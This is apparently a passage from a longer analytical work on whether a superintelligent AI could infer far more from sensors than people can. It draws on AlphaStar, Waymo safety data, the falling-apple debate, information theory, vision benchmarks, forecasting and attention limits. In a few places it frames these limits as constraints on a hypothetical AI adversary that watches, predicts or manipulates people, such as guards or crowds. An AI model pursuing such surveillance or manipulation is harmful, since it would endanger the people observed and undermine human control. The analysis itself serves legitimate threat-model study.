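The best controlled evidence on how much a wider view helps a system that also has to act comes from AlphaStar, an AI that DeepMind built in 2018 and 2019 to play the video game StarCraft II. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Events happen in many places at once, but a human player's screen shows only part of the map in detail. Players have to keep moving this view, called the camera, and whatever they do in one place leaves them less time for the others. Zheng and Meister estimate a professional's throughput at about 10 bits per second, the same as a typist's.

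The game sent the first version of AlphaStar a list of all its own units and all the enemy units visible to them, anywhere on the map, so it didn't need to move a camera. In December 2018 it played five games each against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won them all. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera and could see and act only within the camera's view. MaNa beat that version in an exhibition game.

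One game is very little evidence that AlphaStar won because it could see the whole map, and other things had changed. The camera version was a prototype trained for seven days, while the league of agents that produced its predecessors had run for 14. MaNa had also played five games against similar opponents by then. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives internal ratings in which the camera version was almost as strong as a new version without a camera, and both were well above the two professionals. DeepMind concluded from these ratings that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions, not because it had a wider view.

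Many observers suspected that AlphaStar's real advantage was its control of its units. On average, it made about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, whose total included many rapid repeated key presses. It also took about 350 milliseconds to react, so on average it looked slower than a person. But a few seconds of fighting can decide a game, and in short bursts AlphaStar sometimes made more effective actions than either opponent. Its clicks may also have been more precise. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, judged the complaint about superhuman speed and accuracy mostly correct, but warned that the comparison is harder than it looks.

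Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues ran a better test in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They trained agents with and without the camera to imitate human games, then had both play the strongest standard computer opponent they used. The agent with a camera won 87 percent of its games and the one without won 96 percent, so the wider view removed about two thirds of the losses.

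To get a sense of the size of this effect, we can convert the results into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. The difference is

400 × log₁₀((0.96/0.04) / (0.87/0.13)) ≈ 220 points.

The two agents didn't play each other, but a gap of 220 points predicts that the one with the wider view would win about 78 percent of their games. This estimate is rough because in StarCraft, player A can beat B and B can beat C while A loses to C. The computer opponent was also weak by professional standards, and the agents hadn't yet learned from playing against other agents. The advantage is still clear, but better training can produce one just as large. Extra training on 16,000 games won by strong players raised the win rate against the same computer opponent from 87 to 96 percent.

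Vinyals and colleagues also varied how many actions AlphaStar could take. With a tenth of the normal limit, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,145. Removing the limit also lowered its rating, to 1,392. They suggest that agents with unlimited actions may have spent their training perfecting small maneuvers instead of learning a variety of strategies. If so, a hardware advantage can lead a system to learn worse habits, at least when its training time is limited.

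The final version of AlphaStar used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously online and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players, according to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019). Its camera was a little less restrictive than a person's because it could select its own units anywhere on the map, though a professional player approved the conditions. It had also trained for 44 days, so we can't infer from its success exactly how much the camera limited it. But its ranking shows that a machine can play at a very high level without seeing everything at once.

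### Cars that see in every direction

Driverless cars are the most important real-world test, because a crash has serious consequences and people do the same job on the same streets. Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Together these sensors cover every direction at once, day and night, while a human driver has to choose between the road ahead and the mirrors. But more sensors are not always better. Waymo's fifth-generation cars had 29 cameras, and the company designed the next generation with 13.

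*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers trips without a human driver up to January 2025. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The largest difference was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer collisions with other vehicles that caused injuries. Drivers most need to look several ways at once at intersections, so we would expect this pattern if all-round vision helps.

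Waymo has to report even minor crashes to US regulators, whereas many human drivers never call the police after one. The researchers therefore raised the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes, so the result depends partly on the size of that correction. They also adjusted for where the cars drove, since some streets are more dangerous than others. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at this mileage. Americans have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had fewer than one over 56.7 million miles.

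Waymo employees carried out much of this research. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used a different measure, insurance claims, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* They found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent cars, many of which have automatic braking and other safety features. The insurer Swiss Re worked on the study and has a financial reason to get such numbers right, but Waymo took part too.

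A more independent analysis had less favorable results. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary vehicles. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but crashes were about five times as likely for them as for ordinary vehicles at dawn or dusk, and about twice as likely during turns. The study combined different companies and technologies and lacked data on how far each vehicle had driven, so it is weak evidence about Waymo in particular. It does suggest that automated vehicles have weaknesses that an average can hide.

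None of these studies isolates the effect of seeing more. Waymo's cars also have no driver who might drink, text or fall asleep, and they mostly obey speed limits. Human crash rates include the worst drivers, who cause a disproportionate share of serious crashes. A car with only two forward-facing cameras might achieve much of the improvement if it always drove safely within the rules. A fair test would compare the same driving software with different sets of sensors, similar to the StarCraft comparison.

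The failures are informative because in several of them the car's sensors had worked. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Software that kept track of Herzberg's earlier positions might have saved her, but better sensors would not have.

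In October 2023, a self-driving Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path. It stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Waymo's cars have made similar but less serious mistakes. One drove into a utility pole in Phoenix in 2024, and in 2025 a school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed school buses stopped with their lights flashing. Large wooden poles and flashing yellow buses are easy to detect, but the software misjudged their importance or applied the wrong rule.

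A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different bottleneck. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human to confirm. With lights out across much of the city, requests arrived faster than people could answer them, and cars blocked the streets while they waited. The cars could still take in as much information as before, but the fleet's throughput collapsed because some decisions still depended on people.

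Zheng and Meister forecast that engineers will one day rebuild roads for machines that are much faster than people. So far, robotaxis have instead been adapted to human roads. They read signs painted for human eyes, travel at speeds chosen for human drivers and share the road with those drivers. Their wider view has helped them crash less, but passengers don't arrive much sooner.

That could change if people stopped driving, but braking distance would limit the gain. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and a machine takes 0.1, then at 65 miles an hour the person's car travels about 44 meters before it starts to brake, and the machine's travels about 3. Both cars then need roughly another 60 meters to stop on a dry road, and that distance quadruples when the speed doubles. Faster perception removes most of the distance traveled before braking but doesn't shorten the braking itself. Machines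 that coordinated could drive closer together and cross intersections without stopping, so a road built for them might carry more traffic. The forecast is plausible for such roads, but the safety record of robotaxis on existing streets is not evidence for it.

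## How much more could be inferred from the same scene?

In several of the robotaxi failures, the sensors worked but the software misinterpreted their readings. A better reasoner would have inferred more from the same readings. People disagree about how much more, and the best-known argument concerns a falling apple.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the boldest claim in *That Alien Message* (2008), an essay that is mostly a short story. The stars start to flicker in a pattern that reaches Earth at about one bit per second. After a month and a half, humanity has 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture of another universe. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and the next picture arrives ten years later. By then they have two leading theories of what the first picture shows, and the first 128 bits of the second are enough for them to favor one. The third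 picture shows them how objects accelerate. The fifth and later pictures look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of sensory data. In his view, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

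The argument relies on Bayesian updating, which means revising beliefs according to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. For hypotheses A and B and data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The last ratio is the odds before seeing any data. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of reasoning, sets these odds by simplicity. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program that predicts the data, and gives a program *L* bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. A theory that takes 1,000 more bits to write than its rival therefore starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely. The two become equally likely once the longer theory has given the actual data a probability 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times higher than its rival has. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains 7.4 million bits, so three frames seem to contain more than enough data to identify a theory whose equations fit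 on a postcard.

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what can be inferred. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a repeated message adds nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. The essay argues that these limits lie far above anything people achieve. But Solomonoff induction would need infinite computing power, so no real machine will reach the limits either. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close.

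### Many laws fit the same video

In a 2023 reply, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, took the claim to be that the frames would give a reasoner good grounds for choosing the right equations, since anyone can write down equations at random. The first few images rule out a huge number of possible worlds. Two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly might be enough to suggest solid objects in three dimensions. But further frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

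Newton's theory also has an awkward consequence for someone who has seen only the video. It implies that all masses attract each other, yet two apples dropped side by side don't visibly move together. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a meter apart. The force between them is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

which would move each apple by about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Explaining the fall by attraction also requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. The rule that things accelerate downward is much simpler.

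Even a reasoner who guessed that masses attract couldn't tell from the video whether the force falls with the square or the cube of the distance. General relativity is even harder to infer, because its predictions differ from Newton's only in tiny effects, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics whose code contained neither theory.

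An inverse-square law is a natural guess, because any influence that spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space thins out with the area of a sphere, 4πr². Besides motion, a picture contains information about light, in shadows and water droplets, and Einstein arrived at relativity partly by thinking about light. But an ordinary camera reduces the whole spectrum to three broad color channels, so the file lacks most of the revealing detail. A complete hypothesis must also describe the camera, the lens and the apple, which may take far more bits than the laws of physics do, so the simplest complete hypothesis might contain the wrong laws.

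Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration. That may well be true for an ideal reasoner, but it is of little use if thousands of other theories fit equally well. It also matters less in practice than it seems to, because AI models learn general relativity from textbooks. They would need a camera for local facts, such as who is in a room and what those people are about to do.

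### What thinking can't add

Information theory makes part of titotal's objection exact. Call the state of the world W, the sensor's reading S and the conclusion C. The mutual information between W and S,

I(W;S) = H(W) − H(W|S),

is the number of bits by which the reading reduces an observer's uncertainty about the world. If the conclusion depends on the world only through the reading, the three form a chain, W → S → C, and the data-processing inequality holds:

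I(W;C) ≤ I(W;S).

In words, no processing of a sensor's output can add information about the world that the output lacks. The proof is short. There are two ways to split up what S and C together reveal about W:

I(W;S) + I(W;C|S) = I(W;C) + I(W;S|C).

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has the reading learns nothing more about the world from a conclusion based on it. The last term can't be negative. So I(W;C) can't be larger than I(W;S).

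One of titotal's examples shows the inequality at work. Suppose a camera on the floor films an apple falling from height h₀. If the room is on Earth, the apple's height after *t* seconds is

h = h₀ − ½gt², with g = 9.8 m/s².

If the room is a spaceship far from any planet, accelerating at 9.8 m/s², the floor moves up toward the apple, and the camera records the same heights as it would on Earth. The apple drops 4.9 centimeters in the first tenth of a second and 19.6 in the first two tenths. Both hypotheses give the video the same probability, so the ratio P(D|A)/P(D|B) is 1 and the drop provides zero bits of evidence about which is true. Even a very intelligent observer who thought Earth 1,000 times more likely before watching should think the same afterward.

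A better instrument could distinguish Earth's gravity from the spaceship's acceleration. Earth's gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million for each meter of height, while the spaceship's acceleration produces no comparable change. Over a one-meter fall, this difference shifts the apple by less than a micrometer, far too little for a webcam to detect.

Einstein used this same ambiguity as a starting point for general relativity, reasoning that no experiment in a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. An ambiguity that makes it impossible to settle a question from camera images can still give a good thinker an idea, which is some support for Yudkowsky's weaker claim.

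Observers can learn different amounts from the same scene without violating the inequality. An encrypted message is informative only to someone who has the key, and background knowledge K works like such a key. Given K, the inequality becomes I(W;C|K) ≤ I(W;S|K), where both sides may be much larger than before. A system that had read every book on gardening could learn more from a photograph of a garden than most people could.

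### What people leave in the picture

People often infer far less than the data would allow. The best-studied example is the photograph an eye doctor takes of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. These photographs differ between men and women, but for a long time nobody knew that.

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) trained a neural network on data from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that given one man's photograph and one woman's, it would correctly tell which was which 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It estimated age to within 3.26 years on average. Smoking was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.71.

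Clinicians with no programming experience confirmed the result for sex in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), using software that requires no coding. They trained a model on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health database. The model was right for 86.5 percent of other photographs from that database and 78.6 percent of 252 photographs from a hospital. In the hospital photographs, its accuracy was lower for eyes with disease at the center of the retina (69.4 percent) than for healthy eyes (85.4 percent).

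We can convert this into bits. If men and women are equally common, a person's sex is one bit. A system that is right with probability *q*, and errs equally often in both directions, obtains

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits,

which is 0.43 bits at 86.5 percent accuracy and 0.25 bits at 78.6 percent. According to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, ophthalmologists do no better than chance, so they obtain about zero bits from the same kind of picture. The data-processing inequality is useful here in reverse. Since the network's answer carries 0.43 bits about the patient's sex, the photograph must contain at least that much.

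Delavari and colleagues then tested eyes damaged by diabetes. They selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women had similar ages, ethnicities, blood sugar and severity of disease, which left the network fewer indirect clues. The network reached an AUC of 0.75. Maps of which regions influenced its answer highlighted the center of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. That might mean the disease develops differently in the two sexes, but Delavari and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. Balal, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, assembled 557,468 scans of the front of the eye from 20,542 patients to look for signs of age and sex.

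Nearly a decade after the first result, people still can't say exactly what the networks detect. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a 2026 study of people on the Japanese island of Kumejima, describes the features behind the prediction as elusive, even with maps like those Delavari and colleagues used.

In a second medical case, which worried doctors more, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which doctors can't do. The networks were trained on several large collections of X-rays and achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on images from other hospitals. Body mass index alone predicted race hardly better than chance, and the networks still did well on images filtered until a person couldn't recognize them as X-rays. The signal may come partly from how technicians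 take the pictures, since William Lotter found in 2024 that the settings used to capture and process an X-ray influence the prediction. A network can therefore be right about a patient for reasons that have little to do with the patient's body.

Sound can be recovered from silent video, without a microphone. In 2014, Abe Davis and colleagues filmed a bag of chips through soundproof glass and recovered intelligible speech from its vibrations, which moved the image by a tiny fraction of a pixel. They mostly used cameras that took thousands of frames a second. A camera needs at least two frames per vibration to capture a tone directly, so the million cameras in the earlier example, read at one frame per second, would miss the speech entirely.

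Ordinary photographs also reveal where they were taken. PIGEON, a system that Stanford researchers built in 2023, placed over 40 percent of its guesses within 25 kilometers of the right spot when given Google Street View images from around the world. It also won all six games it played against one of the best human players of GeoGuessr, a game about guessing locations. Expert players use the same clues, such as road markings, soil and utility poles, so this advantage is different in kind from the retinal one. General-purpose chatbots have been able to locate photographs fairly well since 2025, so users no longer need a specialized system.

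These cases support Yudkowsky's view that people waste much of what reaches their eyes, but not the idea that a clever enough mind could work everything out from a few frames. The retinal network with an AUC of 0.97 learned from about 1.8 million labeled images, by Delavari and colleagues' count, while the networks they list that trained on a few thousand scored between 0.60 and 0.75. The studies differ in other ways too, but having many labeled examples seems to have mattered a great deal. Similar success is much less certain when no such examples exist, as in predicting whether one particular guard is about to change a routine.

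### Failing at what people find easy

Current models also miss things that any adult can see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 percent.

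Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. The data-processing inequality suggests one explanation. A model turns the picture into tokens and then reasons about them, so if the tokens leave out the steam above a mug, further reasoning can't recover it. The model can only guess from what mugs are usually like. This would not explain every failure, since a model may also misuse details that the tokens did include.

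The 73 percent is a share of the errors, not an error rate. Kelly and colleagues also built their questions from ones that at least one model had failed, so the test overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the best models improved significantly over the preceding six months.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps with a harder test, *HumanSightBench*. They collected 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and kept only those that three people had independently answered correctly. They then removed questions that models already found easy. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 percent, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. No model scored above 27.5 percent on counting. A system would need to count to keep track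 of people in a crowd, although a program built only for counting might do much better than these general models.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing inference from a scene directly. Its 522 tasks cover things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People scored 93.1 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 percent. Without the pictures it scored 6.6 percent, so it mostly wasn't guessing from the wording. On average, the models did worst at understanding social situations, which would be a serious handicap for a system trying to predict or manipulate the people it watches.

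Guo and colleagues attributed 53 percent of 8,573 failed answers to errors in perception, 41 percent to a failure to infer something hidden, such as a motive or an earlier event, and only 5 percent to faulty logic. Tools that let a model manipulate the image narrowed the gap but did not close it. That fits the explanation above, since a model that can go back to the picture may recover details it lost the first time.

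These weaknesses probably won't last. On Guo and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 30.5 percent in version 5 to 44.6 in version 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT Sol rose from 31.2 percent in version 6 to 46.6 in version 6.1. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the errors of five series of models to estimate how much error would remain if both the model and the number of image tokens grew without limit. For perception, the error fell to almost nothing in 72 percent of the fits, but in another 20 percent at least a fifth of the answers would still be wrong. This suggests that scaling alone would remove most errors of perception but not all. The estimates are extrapolations for existing kinds of model, so a new design could do better.

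### Noise, chaos and forecasts

An adversary would also want to predict what will happen next, and prediction has its own limits. One is noise, the random error in sensor readings. Averaging *n* independent readings reduces this error by a factor of √n, so using a hundred times as many sensors makes the average ten times as precise. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the sensors share.

The other limit is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error e₀ doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it is

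e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T).

Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.1°C that doubles every two days, and that it becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2°C. That takes five doublings, or 10 days. Now add sensors:

| Number of sensors | Initial error | Forecast stays useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Today's number | 0.1°C | 10 days |
| 100 times as many | 0.01°C | 16.6 days |
| 10,000 times as many | 0.001°C | 23.3 days |

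Each hundredfold increase in sensors extends the forecast by the same 6.6 days. A superintelligence could reduce mistakes by building a better model of the weather, but it couldn't remove the error in the initial measurements by reasoning. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this example. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at small scales grow faster, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total may never exceed a few weeks.

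The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued from limits like these that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can usefully be. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala replies that even if such a limit exists, people may be far below it. Sotala's evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. Its questions included whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before a certain date.

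The contest used Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect foresight to 2, with 0.5 for someone who always says fifty-fifty. At the end of the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25, about what someone would score by always giving the correct answer a probability of 65 percent. The others scored 0.37, equivalent to 57 percent. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to 81 percent, though the questions were different and may have been easier. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

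Using public information, the superforecasters even outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. One of their main methods was breaking a question into parts. When asked whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, a radioactive poison, one superforecaster began by listing what would have to be true for each answer, yes or no. A machine could do this for far more questions and consider more factors in each. If some people can forecast three times as far ahead as others from the same news, human performance can't be very close to the limit, at least over periods of months.

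How much more a machine could infer than a person depends on the subject. Sotala cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters and chess masters develop real expertise, but stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly do not. Forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. An AI would also struggle to learn from outcomes that nobody records, though it could study many more of the recorded cases than a person could.

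Some subjects may offer little to learn. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who only read newspapers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who study expert judgment, attribute this to the subject rather than the experts. They ask how the twentieth century would have differed if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The sex of three embryos is three bits of information, which an observer in 1870 could hardly have learned from any number of cameras.

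## Can one network attend to everything at once?

A person can hold about four items in working memory, while a current model can draw on every token in a context window of a million. A model that used all of that information correctly could follow a whole crowd or a hundred conversations without neglecting any of them. But in experiments, models often give the wrong answer even when the right information is in the window. The newest models still do this, though less than those of 2024.

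### How attention works

Take the sentence "The guard dropped the cup because it was hot." To interpret "it", a model has to use the earlier word "cup". For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what the token needs from the others, the key describes what it offers, and the value is the content it passes on. Multiplying the query of "it" with the key of an earlier token, number by number, and adding up the results gives that token's score, *s*. The softmax formula then turns the scores into attention weights:

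aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The attention weights are all positive and add up to one. Unlike the trained weights, they change with every input. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' values, so here two thirds of it comes from the first token.

Much of this happens at once. Every token has its own query, and each layer contains many units called heads that work in parallel. A large model repeats this process across dozens of layers. But each head gives each token only a single weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to. If a head attended equally to 10,000 tokens, each would contribute a ten-thousandth of the result, so a head can't attend to everything and also pass on one item clearly.

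Suppose a token needs one particular earlier token, the target, and *n* competitors each score Δ lower. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(target's score) gives the target's attention weight:

1 / (1 + n × e^(−Δ)).

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) uses this to calculate the gap in scores that the target needs. To guarantee the target an attention weight of 1 − ε, the gap must be at least ln(n(1 − ε)/ε), which is ln *n* for half of the attention.

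| Competitors | Target's attention weight if Δ = 5 | Δ needed for half the attention | Δ needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

A gap between scores that works well for a page of text is therefore almost useless for a long book. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if all scores lie between two fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of items, *n*, grows. In the paper's test, a network trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention more evenly as the sets grew larger.

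I don't think dilution by itself is a severe limit. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so going from a hundred competitors to a million adds 9.2 to it. Most of the million may also be irrelevant enough to score far lower than the example assumes. Designers can change the formula too, for instance by letting a head use only the few highest scores. And dilution affects only whether a head finds the right item, while many of the errors have other causes.

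### Which color goes with which shape?

Binding means keeping track of which features belong to which object. One sample question that Google published from Humanity's First Exam asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A system couldn't answer it if it registered every letter and color but lost track of which color belonged to which letter.

A network could avoid the problem by having a separate internal code for every combination of features. With 20 colors, 20 shapes and 20 textures, it would need 8,000 codes, and what it learned about red squares would not carry over to red circles. Coding each feature separately takes only 60 codes, which also work for combinations absent from its training. But a red square beside a green circle then activates the same codes ("red", "green", "square" and "circle") as a green square beside a red circle. This can cause interference,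 in which one item corrupts another that uses the same internal code. People make this kind of mistake when rushed, sometimes reporting a red square after glimpsing a green square and a red circle.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In one test, the models had to say whether a picture contained a green shape among as many as 50 red ones, and they were always right. In another, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither color nor shape alone identified it. Accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose.

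Counting was similar. The models were very accurate up to five objects and much worse from six onward. They did best when every object had its own color and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike. Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to describe scenes with 8 to 15 objects, and counted the groups of objects in each scene whose features could be mixed up. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form one such group, because a viewer might confuse their features and report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more of these groups.

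In a puzzle about pairs of shapes, GPT-4v identified all the features correctly in 85 percent of cases when the pairs appeared in one image, and in every case when each pair had its own image. The model could evidently recognize the shapes and colors, so much of its difficulty came from handling them together.

### Pointing at one thing at a time

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied the cause inside open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They first compared how Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion trained weights, represents different colored letters. Its representations of two letters were partly alike if the letters shared a color or a shape, as we would expect from a network that represents features separately. They then gave it pictures of 50 objects, one of which was the target. Most of the attention that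 went to the wrong objects went to ones that shared a feature with the target.

Their remedy was to train the model to point to each object in turn before answering, by writing its coordinates and then its color and shape. Another open model, Molmo, already worked this way, and its attention moved from object to object as it wrote. When the researchers replaced its attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, it continued from the later object and skipped those in between. A few attention heads in one layer largely controlled this search.

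Haputhanthri and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen, one that pointed to objects by writing their coordinates and one that answered directly. They trained both on pictures with at most 10 objects and tested them on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing version still counted well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero. In the search task, both versions trained on pictures with one target and were tested on pictures with several. More targets should make the task easier, but only the pointing version could still do it, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut that worked only for the training pictures. Writing dots instead of coordinates worked less well, which suggests that the extra writing was not enough on its own.

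These experiments cover only models with 7 to 12 billion trained weights, and the researchers had to generate example answers for each task. Both versions struggled with photographs of people, even when the number of people in the photograph was one they had trained on.

### Finding the right letter and misreading it

Gong's study uses a text version of the N-back, a standard test of human working memory, to test for interference. Letters appear one after another, and for each one the test-taker says whether it matches the letter N places earlier. In the sequence r, t, k, r with N = 2, the test-taker should compare the last r with t, so the correct answer is no. The first r is a lure because it matches the last letter but appears three places earlier instead of two.

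People find this hard because they have to keep updating what they remember, whereas a language model has the whole sequence in its context window. But all 15 models that Gong tested, which came from three families and had 70 million to 14 billion weights, got worse as N rose. Gong measured sensitivity, d′, the distance between a model's typical responses to matches and to non-matches, in units of their spread. The median fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. If matches and non-matches were equally common, a model with the median d′ that favored neither answer would be right about 90 percent of the time at N = 1 and 60 percent at N = 6, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

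Lures caused most of the errors. At N = 2, the median model wrongly answered "match" to 79 percent of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4 percent of other non-matches.

One possible explanation is that attention is too blurred to separate the target from its neighbors. Another is that the heads find the target, but content from other letters gets mixed in and corrupts the answer. Gong identified the five heads that mattered most in each model and checked where their attention went when the model missed a real match. At N = 2, 3 and 4, they favored a neighboring letter in only 16, 7 and 8 percent of misses, respectively. In the other misses, the heads' output either pointed to the wrong answer or pointed to the right one, which later layers then lost.

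This test is fairly lenient, since the heads only had to give the target as much attention as either neighbor. When the model mistook a lure for a match, the heads usually favored the lure, presumably because they attend to a matching letter wherever it is. But the model's internal activity also contained the information needed to reject the lure. Gong trained a simple classifier on that activity to tell lures from matches, and at N = 2 it correctly identified 95 percent of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches.

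### Why sharper attention helped so little

Gong then tested two interventions in the networks. The first sharpened the top three heads, so that their highest scores took more of the attention, and raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. The second left attention alone and removed half of the internal signal that encoded each non-target item's letter. It raised d′ by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Removing an equally large but randomly chosen part of the signal had almost no effect.

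A simplified version of Gong's formula explains the difference:

d′ = S / √(D + Z).

S is the distance between matches and non-matches in the signal that decides the answer, D is the variance that other letters add to that signal, and Z is the variance from all other noise. If S = 2, D = 3 and Z = 1, then d′ = S/√(D + Z) = 1. Halving the content of the other letters divides D by four, because variance scales with the square of the signal, so d′ rises to 2/√1.75 ≈ 1.5. Sharpening a few heads removes only the unwanted content that comes through them, and most of it comes through many other heads in many layers. If those few heads carry a tenth of the total, sharpening them lowers D to 2.43 and raises d′ to only 1.08.

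Removing the distracting content shows how much the interference worsens performance. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the model's unaided 2.42 at N = 2. It isn't a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target.

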